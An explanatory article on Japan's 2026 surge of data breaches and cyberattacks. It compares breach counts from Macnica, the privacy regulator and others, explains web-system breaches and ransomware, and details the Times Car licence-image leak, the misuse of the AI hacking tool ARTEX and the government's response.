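# Japan's 2026 surge of cyberattacks on major companies

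## What happened in Japan in 2026?

From July 2026, Japanese companies announced thefts of personal data at a record rate. The victims included a car-sharing service, a railway operator, a chain of barbecue restaurants and the government's own Digital Agency. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received 2,094 reports of data breaches between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

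MM Research Institute counted 666 million leaked records in Japan in 2026 by the end of November, 13.4 times the figure for all of 2025, according to the news agency Jiji Press in *Data Breaches after Cyberattacks on Companies Soar in Japan* (2026). A record is one entry of personal data, and one person may account for several. The total is more than five times Japan's population. Some records hold very little, such as the 81 million email addresses exposed in a breach at Arara, a firm that sends email for other companies.

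### Timeline

Most of the dates below are when a company publicly disclosed a breach. The intrusion may have happened weeks or months earlier.

- April to June: the privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month.
- July: the monthly figure passed 200 and kept climbing. Sejiyama (瀬治山, 2026), in *相次ぐWEBシステムからの情報漏洩事案について*, a post on the blog of the security firm Macnica, recalls a first sense at about this time that something abnormal was going on. By 6 October the post's count for the year stood at 119 breaches, 81 of them disclosed since July.
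- September: on the 11th the Digital Agency announced that an intruder had got into the Government Solution Service, a computer system that government bodies share. About 246,000 records on government staff and others may have leaked, according to INTERNET Watch's *ガバメントソリューションサービス（GSS）に不正アクセス、政府職員らの個人情報約24.6万件が漏えいの可能性* (2026). Times Car, a car-sharing service, also suffered an attack that month, and data from roughly 6.6 million of its members' accounts leaked.
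- 1 October: new legal powers of "active cyber defence" took effect. They allow the authorities to monitor for attacks and to disable the servers that attacks come from.
- 5 and 6 October: four companies and a university disclosed attacks within two days. One of them, the restaurant operator Monogatari, had lost more than 10 million pieces of customer information, covering almost everyone registered with it, as Xinhua's *Japan hit by string of cyberattacks, data breaches affecting millions* (2026) recorded.
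- 7 October: IDC Frontier, a cloud subsidiary of SoftBank, reported a ransomware attack.
- 9 October: the National Cybersecurity Office told ministries, local authorities and companies to strengthen their defences. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party held an emergency meeting on the same day, and Masaaki Taira, who heads its cybersecurity strategy headquarters, spoke of "a state of emergency in cyber space". More than 20 major companies had disclosed attacks in recent weeks, by a Financial Times count cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*.
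- 19 October: GMO Cybersecurity's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) confirmed that attackers had used ARTEX, an AI system for breaking into computers, against Japanese companies.
- 26 October: Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called her ministers to an emergency meeting and promised a package of measures by the following week, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*.
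- 28 October: the government disclosed a breach of an official website for information on electricity and gas trading.
- 6 November: the government announced the package, worth 10 billion yen ($63 million), as reported in ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026).
- 13 November: attackers struck KARTE, a service that the company Plaid runs for other businesses, and about 2,200 companies suffered data breaches as a result.
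- Early December: Jiji published MM Research Institute's figures for November in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The institute had counted 237 breaches in the month, 52 of them at firms that provide cloud services to businesses. Until the summer, such firms had accounted for fewer than ten a month.

Breach reports picked up in July and jumped in October, when the regulator received 830 in 16 days. That was about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring. Of those 830 breaches, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people, but four affected more than 10 million each. October and November accounted for 460 million of the year's 666 million leaked records.

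The regulator's figures reflect when companies discovered breaches, because companies must report within three to five days of discovery. Some of the October reports may therefore concern older break-ins. On 7 October Sejiyama was advising organisations to check roughly the past month of their access logs for signs of theft, which can turn up old intrusions as well as new ones. Older break-ins seem unlikely to explain much of the sevenfold rise, but they mean the October peak may not show exactly when the attackers were most active.

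### How a web-system breach works

A web-system breach is the theft or leak of personal data through a website, an app or the server behind it.

Suppose a chain of stationery shops has a membership app. When a member, Ms Sato, opens it, the app sends a request over the internet to the shop's server, which looks up her entry in the membership database and sends back her name, points and last few purchases. The request has to follow a set format that includes her member number and the function to run, such as showing a member's profile. The interface through which an app or web page requests data from a server in this way is called an API. Any other program that can produce a request in the right format can use it too, whether or not the shop intended that.

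Access control is the server's check that a user may see the data or use the function they request. Ms Sato's request includes her member number, 20417, and a token that the server issued when she logged in. A well-built server sends the profile only after confirming that the token is valid and belongs to member 20417.

If the shop's developers write the first check but forget the second, the app still works normally because it only requests the profile of the person using it, so nobody at the shop notices a problem. But a stranger who opens a free account can request member 20418's profile and receive that person's name, address and date of birth. A simple program that works through the numbers can collect the whole membership list without cracking a password, planting a virus or disrupting the app.

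Sejiyama uses logs from real cases to describe several related faults. Some APIs return more data than necessary. For example, the stationery app might display only Ms Sato's points while the server also sends her address and phone number. Some functions meant for members respond to people who have not logged in. In some cases, attackers took a phone app apart, extracted the key it uses with the API, and sent requests that looked legitimate. Some attacks were conspicuous because they put a heavy load on the server or set off notifications to customers. Sejiyama suggests that this may be one reason why so many organisations, large and small, found something to disclose.

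The missing check in the example is a mistake in the shop's own code, so no software supplier can issue a patch for it. Other breaches start from a known vulnerability, a publicly catalogued software flaw that usually has a patch available. A flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a patch is a zero-day. Flaws in widely shared software can alarm many organisations at once. *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) reported that companies and governments hurried to protect themselves in late October after the disclosure of vulnerabilities in PHP, a common programming language, and that the bank Mizuho was among those that took emergency measures.

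### Ransomware attacks

In a ransomware attack, intruders lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. Typically they get into the internal network, gain administrator privileges and encrypt the machines that the business runs on. They often also delete or encrypt the backups that the company would have used to rebuild its systems (NTT DATA, *グローバルセキュリティ動向四半期レポート 2025年度 第3四半期*, 2026). Even intact backups can be unsafe, because the attackers may already have been inside the network when the company made them. At the stationery chain, a ransomware attack could stop the tills and the warehouse for weeks, whereas a web-system breach would leave the tills working while somebody copied the membership list.

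News reports in October tended to group these incidents together. Xinhua reported a suspected ransomware attack on Osaka Metropolitan University, which stopped about 500 servers and led to cancelled lectures, alongside data breaches at four companies, but added that nothing disclosed so far linked them. Stanciuc likewise treated the ransomware attack on IDC Frontier as part of the same wave as the Times Car leak.

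Some of the confusion comes from the companies' announcements, which often use the phrase "unauthorised access". The phrase could describe either kind of attack, and Trend Micro's *2025年の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2025) notes that organisations tend to use it before they know the details. The theme-park operator Huis Ten Bosch first described an August 2025 incident as unauthorised access and later as ransomware.

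Some cases are borderline, including a data theft that became extortion at GMO Internet Group, the parent of GMO Cybersecurity. In October the group's chief executive said that a hacker had demanded $50 million in connection with a hack, and hackers then claimed to have published sensitive customer data from the group.

Ransomware caused some of the most conspicuous damage in the two years before the surge. An attack on the publisher Kadokawa in June 2024 kept some of its websites and online services down for up to four and a half months. According to NTT DATA, it cost the company about 8.3 billion yen in sales and 4.7 billion yen in operating profit for the year to March 2025. In September 2025, another attack disabled the brewer Asahi's order and shipment systems, and its logistics did not fully return to normal until February 2026. Asahi expected revenue for the last quarter of 2025 to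 be roughly 70 to 90% of the previous year's level. More than 1.5 million records may also have leaked, according to Trend Micro. Yet by Trend Micro's count, the total number of incidents disclosed in Japan fell from 622 in 2024 to 559 in 2025, and the number of ransomware attacks among them fell from 98 to 87.

### Service providers, penetration testing and AI agents

A service provider is an outside firm that runs systems or holds data for many client companies. A stationery chain might use one to handle its online orders, and the provider's server would then hold its customers' addresses alongside those of every other client's customers. An intrusion at GoQSystem, which provides online shops with sales management software, leaked about 4.98 million order records belonging to 1,694 companies, according to INTERNET Watch's *EC管理システムの「GoQSystem」に不正アクセス、1694社・約498万件の注文情報が漏えい* (2026). This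 could be counted as a single breach or as a separate breach for each company affected.

Penetration testing means trying to break into a system, with authorisation, to find its weaknesses. The stationery chain could have hired testers to try other people's member numbers before a thief did. Much of this work is trial and error, in which the tester sends a request, reads the response and decides what to try next. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that chooses each action based on the result of the last. It can go through the same cycle without a person directing each step.

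ARTEX is a Chinese-developed system that uses AI agents for penetration testing. Japan Today reported that its developer said it designed the tool to help organisations strengthen their defences. But a thief can use the same technique as a tester, without the owner's permission. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) warned on 4 December that the tool automates hacking even for people with minimal computer skills.

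Journalists had raised the possibility of AI before the confirmation of 19 October. On 8 October, Gonzalez (2026) wrote in *Companies in Japan, South Korea hit by major cyberattacks* of concerns that AI might be "turbo-charging" hackers' efforts. By 30 October, Anderson and colleagues were describing the whole wave as "AI-powered". That term could mean AI-driven, where an agent carries out the stages of an attack, or AI-assisted, where people lead the attack and use AI to plan it or write tools. A company that announces only "unauthorised access" does not reveal whether its attackers used AI at all.

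## What does "more than 100 cyberattacks" count?

*A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (Martins, 2026), published on the technology news site ITPro on 23 October, refers to "over 100 cyber attacks" on major sectors in Japan that year. The exact number in the article is 119, which is the number of web-system breaches that organisations in Japan disclosed between 1 January and 6 October 2026. This figure comes from Yutaka Sejiyama's 7 October post on Macnica's blog.

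Sejiyama counted 62 such breaches in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 119 in 2026, for a total of 265. Martins gave the 2025 figure as 86, but only 84 fits that total. The ITPro article also gave 68% as the share of attacks "occurring since July". In Sejiyama's post, 68% is the share that organisations disclosed since July (81 of the 119), regardless of when the break-ins happened.

Not all the victims were major companies. Sejiyama counted organisations of any size, and the breached systems include a library's catalogue search and a page for booking seats on a sightseeing train. For large firms, the relevant count is the Financial Times' figure of more than 20 companies, which Martins also cites.

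### The rate before and after July

Of the 119 breaches, 81 came between 1 July and 6 October, a period of 98 days, or 3.2 months. That is about 25 a month. This leaves 38 for January to June, or about 6 a month.

| Period | Breaches disclosed | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62 | 5 |
| 2025 | 84 | 7 |
| January to June 2026 | 38 | 6 |
| 1 July to 6 October 2026 | 81 | 25 |

By this measure, disclosures were no more frequent in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, and all of the year's increase came after June. At the 2025 rate, there would have been about 23 disclosures in those 98 days.

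Macnica had counted 216 breaches by late October, 2.6 times the figure for all of 2025, according to Li (2026), in *新型態網攻激增！日本警告：網站成駭客入侵主要破口*, a 28 October article on a Taiwanese news site. That is 97 more breaches in about three weeks, which exceeds the total for 2025. The increase averages more than four a day, compared with less than one a day between July and 6 October. The daily rate is rough because Li does not say when Macnica closed the count, and some of the 97 may be earlier disclosures that Macnica found late.

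### What Macnica included and left out

Sejiyama worked only from public announcements, so the 119 do not include breaches that a company kept quiet or never noticed. Mimura (三村, 2026), in *国内Web・アプリの情報漏えい公表119件、約7割が7月以降*, describes the 119 as leaks and suspected leaks, so a company did not have to confirm a theft to be counted.

A breach at a service provider counts once, however many of its clients announce it. Under this rule, the November attack on KARTE would add one to the total, not 2,200.

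The count excludes ransomware attacks. Sejiyama also left out some web-system breaches that seemed to be the work of other groups. In one type of excluded breach, criminals target hotels with phishing messages to get into their booking systems. In another, they try to log in to customers' accounts with IDs and passwords stolen from a different website, which works when people reuse their passwords.

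Sejiyama had to use some judgement in leaving these out, because the search was for breaches that resembled the current wave and most announcements contain little detail. In 65 of the 81 announcements since July, the victim did not explain how the attackers got in. Sejiyama could therefore have counted a reused-password attack that the victim described only as "unauthorised access", or left out a breach that belonged in the count. The search may also be circular, because looking for cases like those of summer 2026 will tend to turn up fewer in 2024 if attackers worked differently then.

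The count of 119 leaves out so much that it far underestimates the number of cyberattacks on Japanese companies in 2026. Macnica's separate count of ransomware attacks from January to October is twice as high.

### Why disclosures can rise when attacks do not

Suppose attackers broke into ten companies every month from January to September and nobody noticed. In October a warning leads 60 of those companies to check their logs, and all 60 announce a breach. A chart of disclosures would show none for nine months and then 60 in October, even though the rate of break-ins had stayed the same.

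Some intrusions were disclosed long after they began. セカヤサAIブログ's *2026年 情報漏洩・不正アクセスTier表* (2026), a blog page that collects breach announcements, lists one intrusion that lasted from 29 January to 17 September and another from 21 May to 1 August. An announcement giving the first pair of dates cannot have come out before 17 September, so a count of disclosures could place an intrusion that began in January in the autumn. The blog marks the intrusion date as unconfirmed for many other breaches, including those at Times Car and Monogatari. Without those dates, outsiders cannot reorder Macnica's series by intrusion date.

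Warnings do not explain the rise that Sejiyama found between July and 6 October, because the main warnings came over the next three days. They were issued by Sejiyama, the National Cybersecurity Office and JPCERT/CC, which coordinates Japan's response to computer security incidents. Earlier victims' announcements may have prompted other companies to look for attacks, and companies may have noticed the more conspicuous attacks without looking. But companies would have had to look much more than before to produce a fourfold rise.

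The warnings could explain more of what happened afterwards, including part of the increase from 119 to 216. According to one commentary Li cites, October's bad news was reported all at once, but many of the affected systems had been breached earlier.

Evidence of the attacks themselves would help to settle the matter, and the security firm LAC has some. It runs an emergency centre that companies call when they suspect an intrusion, often before they have announced anything. In *国内で相次ぐWebシステムからの情報漏えい* (2026), LAC reported that server break-ins made up a much larger share of its cases than before, and it did not regard the leaks since July as a passing problem. Mimura puts the share at 52% of the centre's call-outs. However, the share could have risen because other kinds of case became rarer, and companies call LAC only after they have noticed something.

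Attempted attacks are a more direct measure, because security systems can detect them whether or not the target finds a breach. Li reports about 1.07 billion detected attacks on websites between July and September, or roughly 135 a second. More than half were scans, in which a program checks a site for possible ways in. Attempts at SQL injection, a technique for sending unauthorized commands to a database through a website, were 1.8 times as common in September as in July. Nearly all of the detected attacks must have failed, since far fewer breaches were disclosed. Still, they suggest that attackers became more active over the summer, and that the rise in disclosures was not only due to companies finding old break-ins.

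### Reports to the privacy regulator

The Personal Information Protection Commission receives reports directly from companies, including ones that the public may never hear about. The commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives the number of reports of unauthorised access by month:

| Month (2026) | Reports |
|---|---|
| April | 166 |
| May | 163 |
| June | 185 |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
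| September | 303 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 |

The 750 reports from July to September are about nine times Macnica's 81 disclosures, even though Macnica's count covers six more days. One reason is that a service provider and its client may both report the same event. In principle, a breach at a provider with 400 clients could generate nearly half of the 830 reports in October. The commission does not say how many reports overlap.

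In other respects its figures are too low. They leave out government bodies, as well as financial and telecommunications companies, which report through other ministries. They are also preliminary, and in 197 of the 830 October cases the company did not yet know how many people the breach had affected.

The same regulator also publishes much larger numbers. It received 19,417 reports of personal data breaches in fiscal 2025, down from 21,007 the year before, according to Jiji Press in *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* (2026). The figure for unauthorised access in fiscal 2025 was only 1,256. The larger total covers breaches of all kinds, including those at government agencies and those that involve no hacker, such as a hospital posting a patient's records to the wrong address. For April to June 2026 the overall number was 6,101, according to MLex's *Japan sees rise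 in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026), compared with 514 in the table above. A headline about "data breaches reported to the regulator" could refer to either series.

### Ransomware counts

Xinhua's *Ransomware attacks on Japanese companies more than double since 2021* (2026) cites Macnica's figures of 239 ransomware attacks from January to October 2026 and 228 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about a quarter, from 19 to 24, a much smaller increase than in web-system breaches. The National Cybersecurity Office similarly said on 26 October that ransomware had continued at a high level while web-system cases surged that month, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026).

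Macnica's ransomware figures include attacks in which the intruders stole data without encrypting anything. In slides covering the period to the end of 2023, Macnica (2024) said it compiled them from victims' press releases and claims that ransomware groups post on the dark web. It left out leaks through websites and warned that the true number of victims could be several times higher.

If those rules still apply, the ransomware and web-system series should not overlap, but adding 239 to 119 would still not give a consistent total. Every web-system case was announced by the organisation concerned, while some of the ransomware victims may never have confirmed an attack. The periods also end more than three weeks apart, and organisations were disclosing several web-system cases a day during those weeks.

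Other ransomware counts for 2025 vary widely with the method used. Trend Micro found 87 attacks that organisations had disclosed. The police knew of 226, according to Miyagi Prefectural Police's *ランサムウェア被害 多発中* (2026), a leaflet for local businesses. That is almost identical to Macnica's 228, probably by coincidence. Some victims go to the police without telling the public, and the police may never hear about some of the attacks that criminals boast about.

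The security firm S2W counts only victims that appear on the websites where ransomware groups publish stolen data. It found 64 from Japan in the first half of 2026, 1.6 times its half-year average for 2025, according to TECH+'s *日本のランサムウェア被害が約1.6倍に、S2Wが2026年上半期の脅威動向を公開* (2026). That is about 11 a month, less than half of Macnica's rate.

### Counts of leaked records

MM Research Institute's total of 666 million for January to November, published on 8 December, measures the amount of data that leaked. Jiji's English report, *Data Breaches after Cyberattacks on Companies Soar in Japan*, calls it the "number of data breaches" and gives it in "cases". Two days earlier, in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*, Jiji had used "cases" for a different measure, the institute's count of incidents, which was 237 for November.

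A few very large breaches can make up most of a total like this. The institute's 13.4-fold increase implies that about 50 million records leaked in all of 2025, fewer than the 81 million email addresses from Arara alone. Without Arara, the 2026 total would still be nearly 12 times that of 2025.

Several other organisations have tried to measure the scale:

- The privacy regulator's reports add up to about 260 million people affected between April and mid-October, with many people in the total more than once, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).
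- The Japanese Communist Party's policy committee counted 447 publicly disclosed leaks in 2026 by 23 October, involving about 330 million records, according to the party's newspaper in しんぶん赤旗's *個人情報漏えい３．３億件か/今年に入り急増 深刻な「本人確認」は１６１万件に* (2026). It included data that had only possibly leaked, and it covered banks and government offices.
- Tokyo Shoko Research, a corporate research firm, found that January to October was already enough to make 2026 the worst year on record, with ten leaks of 10 million records or more, as reported by Imai (今井, 2026), in *2026年の個人情報漏えい、最大は佐川急便で約5,323万件 1～10月で過去最悪を更新【TSR調べ】*.

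The Communist Party counted 447 leaks and Macnica counted 216 breaches, both from public announcements, and the two counts ended within days of each other. The party's total is about twice Macnica's, mainly because Macnica was looking for a particular kind of attack.

### Comparing the counts

The table below lists the main figures, including those from the security firm Recorded Future. According to Li, the firm recorded 918 reports of Japan-related cyberattacks in the third quarter of 2026, up from 621 in the second.

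| Count | 2026 figure | Earlier figure | What adds one to the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macnica, web-system breaches | 119, to 6 October | 84 in 2025 | A breach that an organisation disclosed (one per provider, however many clients) | Sejiyama |
| Macnica, later total | 216, to late October | 84 in 2025 | The same | Li |
| Macnica, ransomware | 239, January to October | 228 in 2025 | An attack that the victim disclosed or the attackers claimed | Xinhua |
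| Privacy regulator | 830, 1 to 16 October | 163 to 185 a month, April to June | A company's report of unauthorised access (provider and clients may each file one) | The commission |
| Recorded Future | 918, July to September | 621, April to June | A report of a Japan-related cyberattack | Li |
| MM Research Institute, incidents | 237, November | None given | A data breach | *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* |
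| MM Research Institute, records | 666 million, January to November | About 50 million in 2025 (implied) | One leaked record | *Data Breaches after Cyberattacks on Companies Soar in Japan* |

A single break-in can add a different number to each row. Under Macnica's rules, the intrusion at GoQSystem is one breach. The regulator could receive as many as 1,695 reports of it, if GoQSystem and all 1,694 affected clients each filed one, and a count of records would rise by 4.98 million. Adding the rows together would count the same event several times in different units. Dividing 666 million records by Macnica's 216 breaches would give a misleading average of about 3 million records per breach, because the records come from many breaches that Macnica did not count.

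The counts' growth rates are safer to compare, as long as each count's rules stayed the same. Between the second and third quarters, reports to the regulator rose by 46%, from 514 to 750, and Recorded Future's figure rose by 48%. Macnica's monthly rate for web-system breaches roughly quadrupled between the first half of the year and the period from July to 6 October. The broader counts include many kinds of attack that did not grow nearly as much, so the summer's increase seems to have been concentrated in web-system breaches.

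Reports to the regulator rose about fivefold in October, from about 10 a day in September to 52 a day in the first half of the month. If Li's figure of 216 is right, Macnica's daily rate also rose about fivefold after 6 October. Because Macnica counts each service provider only once, this similar rise makes it unlikely that duplicate reports from providers' clients explain most of the regulator's increase. Old break-ins could still distort both counts, since a company that finds one may both report it to the regulator and announce it publicly.

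## Which companies and sectors lost data?

Organisations that disclosed leaks in 2026 include a car-sharing service, an airline, a shipping line, a brokerage, restaurants and several government bodies. Some confirmed that data had left their systems, while others found only that an intruder could have reached the data and announced a possible leak. News reports sometimes presented a possible leak as confirmed, as with the railway operator JR East.

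### Times Car

The best-documented breach is at Times Car, owned by the parking company Park24. In its first notice (タイムズカー, 2026), Times Car said it detected an intruder at 9:07 on 25 September and had closed the way in and blocked the attacker's connections by 7:25 the next morning. Yamaguchi (山口, 2026) reports in *免許証画像が漏れると何が“ヤバい”のか タイムズカーで最大約660万件の個人情報漏えいで考えられる「3つのリスク」* that the intruder took members' data during those 22 hours, which would mean data was still leaving after the company had noticed the intrusion. Customers could book cars as usual throughout.

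The data stolen from Times Car included names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers, email addresses, licence details and passwords. The passwords were encrypted in a form that is hard to reverse. Credit card numbers did not leak, because the company did not keep them in the breached system.

The company's early estimate of 6.6 million accounts included identity documents for about 1.6 million, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *Japanese Car-Sharing Site Times Car Data Breach Affects 6.6M Accounts*. On 23 October Park24 published the results of an outside investigation, which Otsu (オオツ, 2026) summarised in *タイムズカー情報漏えい、お見舞金3000円と発表 集団訴訟へ弁護士が来週会見*:

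- Investigators confirmed that 6,628,007 records had left the system.
- They found traces of 1,464,800 encrypted images of licences and other identity documents leaving too.
- The intruder had also gained access to another 891,602 images, but the investigators found no sign that these had left.

Encryption makes an image unreadable to anyone without the key, so the harm depends partly on whether the intruder also got the key. A company's systems use the key whenever staff view an image, and an intruder with enough access to those systems may be able to find it.

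Many of the victims no longer used the service. According to Yamaguchi, the leak covered former members and even people who had started signing up but never finished. Park24 had been keeping licence images for seven years after a member left. It said it did this because corporate tax law required it to keep transaction records, but Okada (岡田, 2026) pointed out in *タイムズカー、退会者の免許証画像も「7年」保存していた理由 パーク24に聞いた* that the law gives no basis for storing pictures of licences.

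On 16 October Park24 changed its rules so that staff would delete each image as soon as they had checked a new member's registration (Umebayashi [梅林], 2026, *タイムズカー、退会後も7年間保管していた免許証画像を全削除へ 約660万アカウント分の漏えい受け*). A week later it promised to delete all the images it still held by the end of the month (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *タイムズカー情報漏えい、“お見舞金”3000円支払いへ 本人確認書類は全削除*). If Park24 had followed the new rule from the start, the intruder would have found almost no images to take.

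Park24 offered 3,000 yen (about $19) to each customer whose identity images were leaked, and nothing to those whose leaked data included only names, addresses and similar details. If each of the 1,464,800 images belonged to a different customer, the payments would total about 4.4 billion yen, most of the 5.5 billion yen special loss reported in 日本時事新聞's *タイムズカー情報漏えい、免許証画像146万件流出でお見舞金3000円 特損55億円* (2026). A lawyer recruiting customers for a group lawsuit called the sum far too low and questioned why the other customers would get nothing.

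### Other transport and travel companies

Nippon Rent-A-Car disclosed in late September that an outsider might have viewed its members' licence numbers and other details (Hayashi [林], 2026, *金融庁、本人確認の「ICチップ一本化」へ早期移行を要請 免許証画像の漏えい相次ぎ*). Unlike Times Car, it did not report a theft of licence images.

JR East announced on 9 October that it could not rule out a leak, according to INTERNET Watch's *JR東日本「えきねっと」「大人の休日倶楽部」で個人情報約206万件が漏えいの可能性、IDCFクラウドへの攻撃の影響で* (2026). Part of the outside service it uses to email its members had stopped working after a ransomware attack on IDC Frontier on 7 October. The attack was not on JR East's own systems. Martins and Stanciuc both reported that JR East had lost 1.67 million email addresses, but the company's announcement did not confirm a loss.

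The figure of 1.67 million covers only JR East's ticket-booking site, Eki-net. Mimura (2026) reports in *JR東日本「えきねっと」約167万件、「大人の休日倶楽部」約39万件の個人情報漏洩の恐れ* that up to 390,000 members of a travel club for older customers might also have been affected. Including the group's View Card credit card and other services, the total reached about 6.09 million records, according to 每经网's *东日本铁路公司609万条个人信息可能外泄* (2026). JR East said that no names, postal addresses or card numbers had leaked.

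Skyticket, a site for comparing and booking cheap flights, confirmed a larger leak. INTERNET Watch reported that by 9 October the company had disclosed three intrusions, the loss of more than 14 million records, and one confirmed case of misuse.

The delivery company Sagawa Express tops Tokyo Shoko Research's list of leaks for January to October, with about 53.23 million records. That is eight times as many as Times Car lost.

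Two disclosures came well before the surge. In February Japan Airlines said an intruder had got into its booking system for same-day luggage delivery from airports to hotels. The details of up to 28,000 users may have leaked, according to Xinhua's *Japan Airlines* (2026). On 24 March the shipping company NYK detected an intruder in a system its group uses to buy ship fuel. NYK (2026) announced in April that the intruder had taken data, including personal information about people at its business partners and elsewhere.

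### Shops, restaurants and finance

The largest known leak in the restaurant trade is at Monogatari. Some lists of victims instead name Yakiniku King, a barbecue chain that Monogatari runs, so the two names almost certainly refer to the same breach.

The convenience-store chain Lawson, the second-hand bookseller Bookoff and the brokerage Daiwa Securities had reported leaks of customer data by 12 October, according to Stanciuc, who cites the Associated Press but gives no totals. Daiwa and GMO Internet Group, whose businesses include currency trading, are among the few financial companies named as victims.

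### Government bodies

The Digital Agency's breach in September was the largest known government case. In early October JOGMEC, the state agency that secures supplies of metals and energy, announced that about 8,500 email addresses might have leaked. About 1,100 belonged to its staff and officers, and the other 7,400 to people outside JOGMEC, according to Mimura (2026), in *金属鉱物資源機構（JOGMEC）に不正アクセス、約8,500件のメールアドレスが漏えいの恐れ*.

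JOGMEC's leak was small, but a list of an agency's contacts can help an attacker write convincing emails to them. Mimura compares the leak with a case at the textile maker Toyobo in which intruders broke into one account after another.

Anderson and colleagues report a breach of the official website for electricity and gas trading but mention no loss of personal data, so the breach may not have leaked any data.

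### Unconfirmed names

Li also names Tokyo Metro, Citizen Watch, the software company Sourcenext and Burger King's Japanese business as victims. The names come from two online round-ups, and Li gives no date, number of records or type of data for any of them. Li's article also links Lawson to the FamilyMart group, although the two are rival chains. The table below omits these four companies because the evidence is too weak, though they may well have suffered breaches.

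### The disclosures compared

The table leaves out leaks through service providers, including JR East's. The reports on Lawson, Bookoff, Daiwa and Sagawa do not make clear whose systems the attackers entered, so some of these leaks may also have come through providers.

| Organisation | Disclosed in 2026 | Data | Records | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines | February | Luggage-delivery bookings | Up to 28,000 users | Possible |
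| NYK | April | Data from a fuel-buying system | Not given | Confirmed |
| Digital Agency | 11 September | Details of government staff and others | About 246,000 | Possible |
| Times Car | 25 September | Members' details | 6,628,007 | Confirmed on 23 October |
| Times Car | 25 September | Encrypted identity images | 1,464,800 | Traces of a transfer |
| Nippon Rent-A-Car | Late September | Licence numbers and other details | Not given | Possible |
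| JOGMEC | Early October | Email addresses | About 8,500 | Possible |
| Monogatari | Early October | Customer information | More than 10 million | Reported as a leak |
| Skyticket | By 9 October | Personal information | More than 14 million | Confirmed |
| Lawson, Bookoff, Daiwa Securities | By 12 October | Customer data | Not given | Reported as leaks |
| Sagawa Express | By the end of October | Personal information | About 53.23 million | Reported as a leak |
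| Electricity and gas trading site | 28 October | Not given | Not given | Breach confirmed, leak unclear |

Large consumer businesses dominate the table partly because journalists are more likely to cover them. Most breaches that companies reported to the privacy regulator in the first half of October were smaller.

### Types of site and data

Macnica's 119 breaches give a better idea of the typical victim. Attacks on Japanese web systems used to fall mainly on online shops, where thieves could steal credit card numbers. Sejiyama sorted the breached sites by purpose and found that recent breaches also involve membership services, customer support and systems that companies use for their own work. Besides the library catalogue and the sightseeing train, the breaches affected a university's booking page for its seminar house and a system for managing event ticket refunds.

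Sejiyama also looked at what the attackers took, or may have taken, in the 81 breaches disclosed since July. In 11 cases, the data was limited to names and contact details, and in another nine, to basic registration details such as addresses and dates of birth. These 20 cases are about a quarter of the total. Information of this kind is hard to misuse on its own, and criminals have usually preferred data they can make money from.

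Sejiyama concludes that the attackers probably tried any public website that handled personal data and took whatever they could get, rather than picking out particular companies. When a method worked on one site, they probably looked for other sites built with the same technology and tried it there. This would explain why a library and a car-sharing service both fell victim within the same few months.

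The stolen data is the weaker evidence for this argument. Attackers often cannot tell what a database holds before they get in, so stealing little of value does not show that they chose the target at random. Three quarters of the cases also fell outside the two most limited groups. The variety of sites is more persuasive, because a thief who wanted valuable data would have little reason to start with a library catalogue.

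Sejiyama's rules for choosing cases do not easily explain the change, because the same rules applied to 2024 and 2025, when online shops made up a larger share of the victims. The pattern describes the wave as a whole, so attackers could still have singled out some of the larger companies, such as Times Car, for the data they were likely to hold.

### Why licence images matter

Someone who steals an email address can use it to send spam or phishing messages meant to trick the recipient into giving away a password or card number. These messages do harm only if the recipient is fooled, and the owner can abandon the address.

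Stolen passwords are fairly easy to replace. Intruders accessed about 12.2 million email addresses and 7.6 million passwords in a system that the telecoms company KDDI runs for internet providers, and KDDI expected the affected users to finish changing their passwords within days, according to Jiji Press' *12 M. Email Addresses, 7 M. Passwords Breached in KDDI Cyberattack* (2026).

A driving licence shows a person's name, address, date of birth and face. Yamaguchi points out that people cannot reset their face or date of birth as they would a password. Tuoi Tre News' *Driver's license data breaches becoming major concern in Japan* (2026) reports that many people hurried to get their licences reissued after the Times Car leak. But a new licence would show the same face and date of birth, and the thief would still have a picture of the old one.

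The main danger is that criminals could use the images to pass online identity checks. Suppose Ms Sato, the stationery shop's customer, opens a bank account on her phone. She photographs her licence and her face, and the bank compares the two. A criminal with a readable scan of her licence could try to pass the same check to open an account, get a credit card or take out a loan in her name.

A scan of the card should not be enough to pass a bank's identity check, because banks must also verify the customer's face and the card's thickness, which a flat picture does not show. A criminal would need to fake both convincingly. But the scan supplies genuine details for the fake, and the financial regulator warned in October that impersonation techniques were becoming more sophisticated.

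Identity images made up a small part of the data that leaked in 2026. The Japanese Communist Party's count of about 330 million leaked records included 1.61 million used for identity checks, or about one in 200. The 1.6 million that Times Car initially estimated it had lost would account for almost all of these. The possible leak at JR East involved about four times as many records as the theft of images from Times Car, but Times Car customers had much more reason to worry.

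### The warning to banks

On 9 October, two weeks after Times Car detected its intruder, Japan's financial regulator issued a warning to banks and other financial institutions. In *現下の情勢を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化と各種取引申込等における対応について* (2026), the Financial Services Agency explained that attackers had repeatedly broken into online services and stolen customer data, including images of driving licences. It made three requests:

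- Institutions should review their security, including the risks from outside suppliers, and fix any weaknesses promptly.
- When they check a customer's identity remotely, they should look again for anything unnatural in the pictures of the document and the customer's face.
- They should stop relying on pictures of documents as soon as possible, and read the chip inside the document instead.

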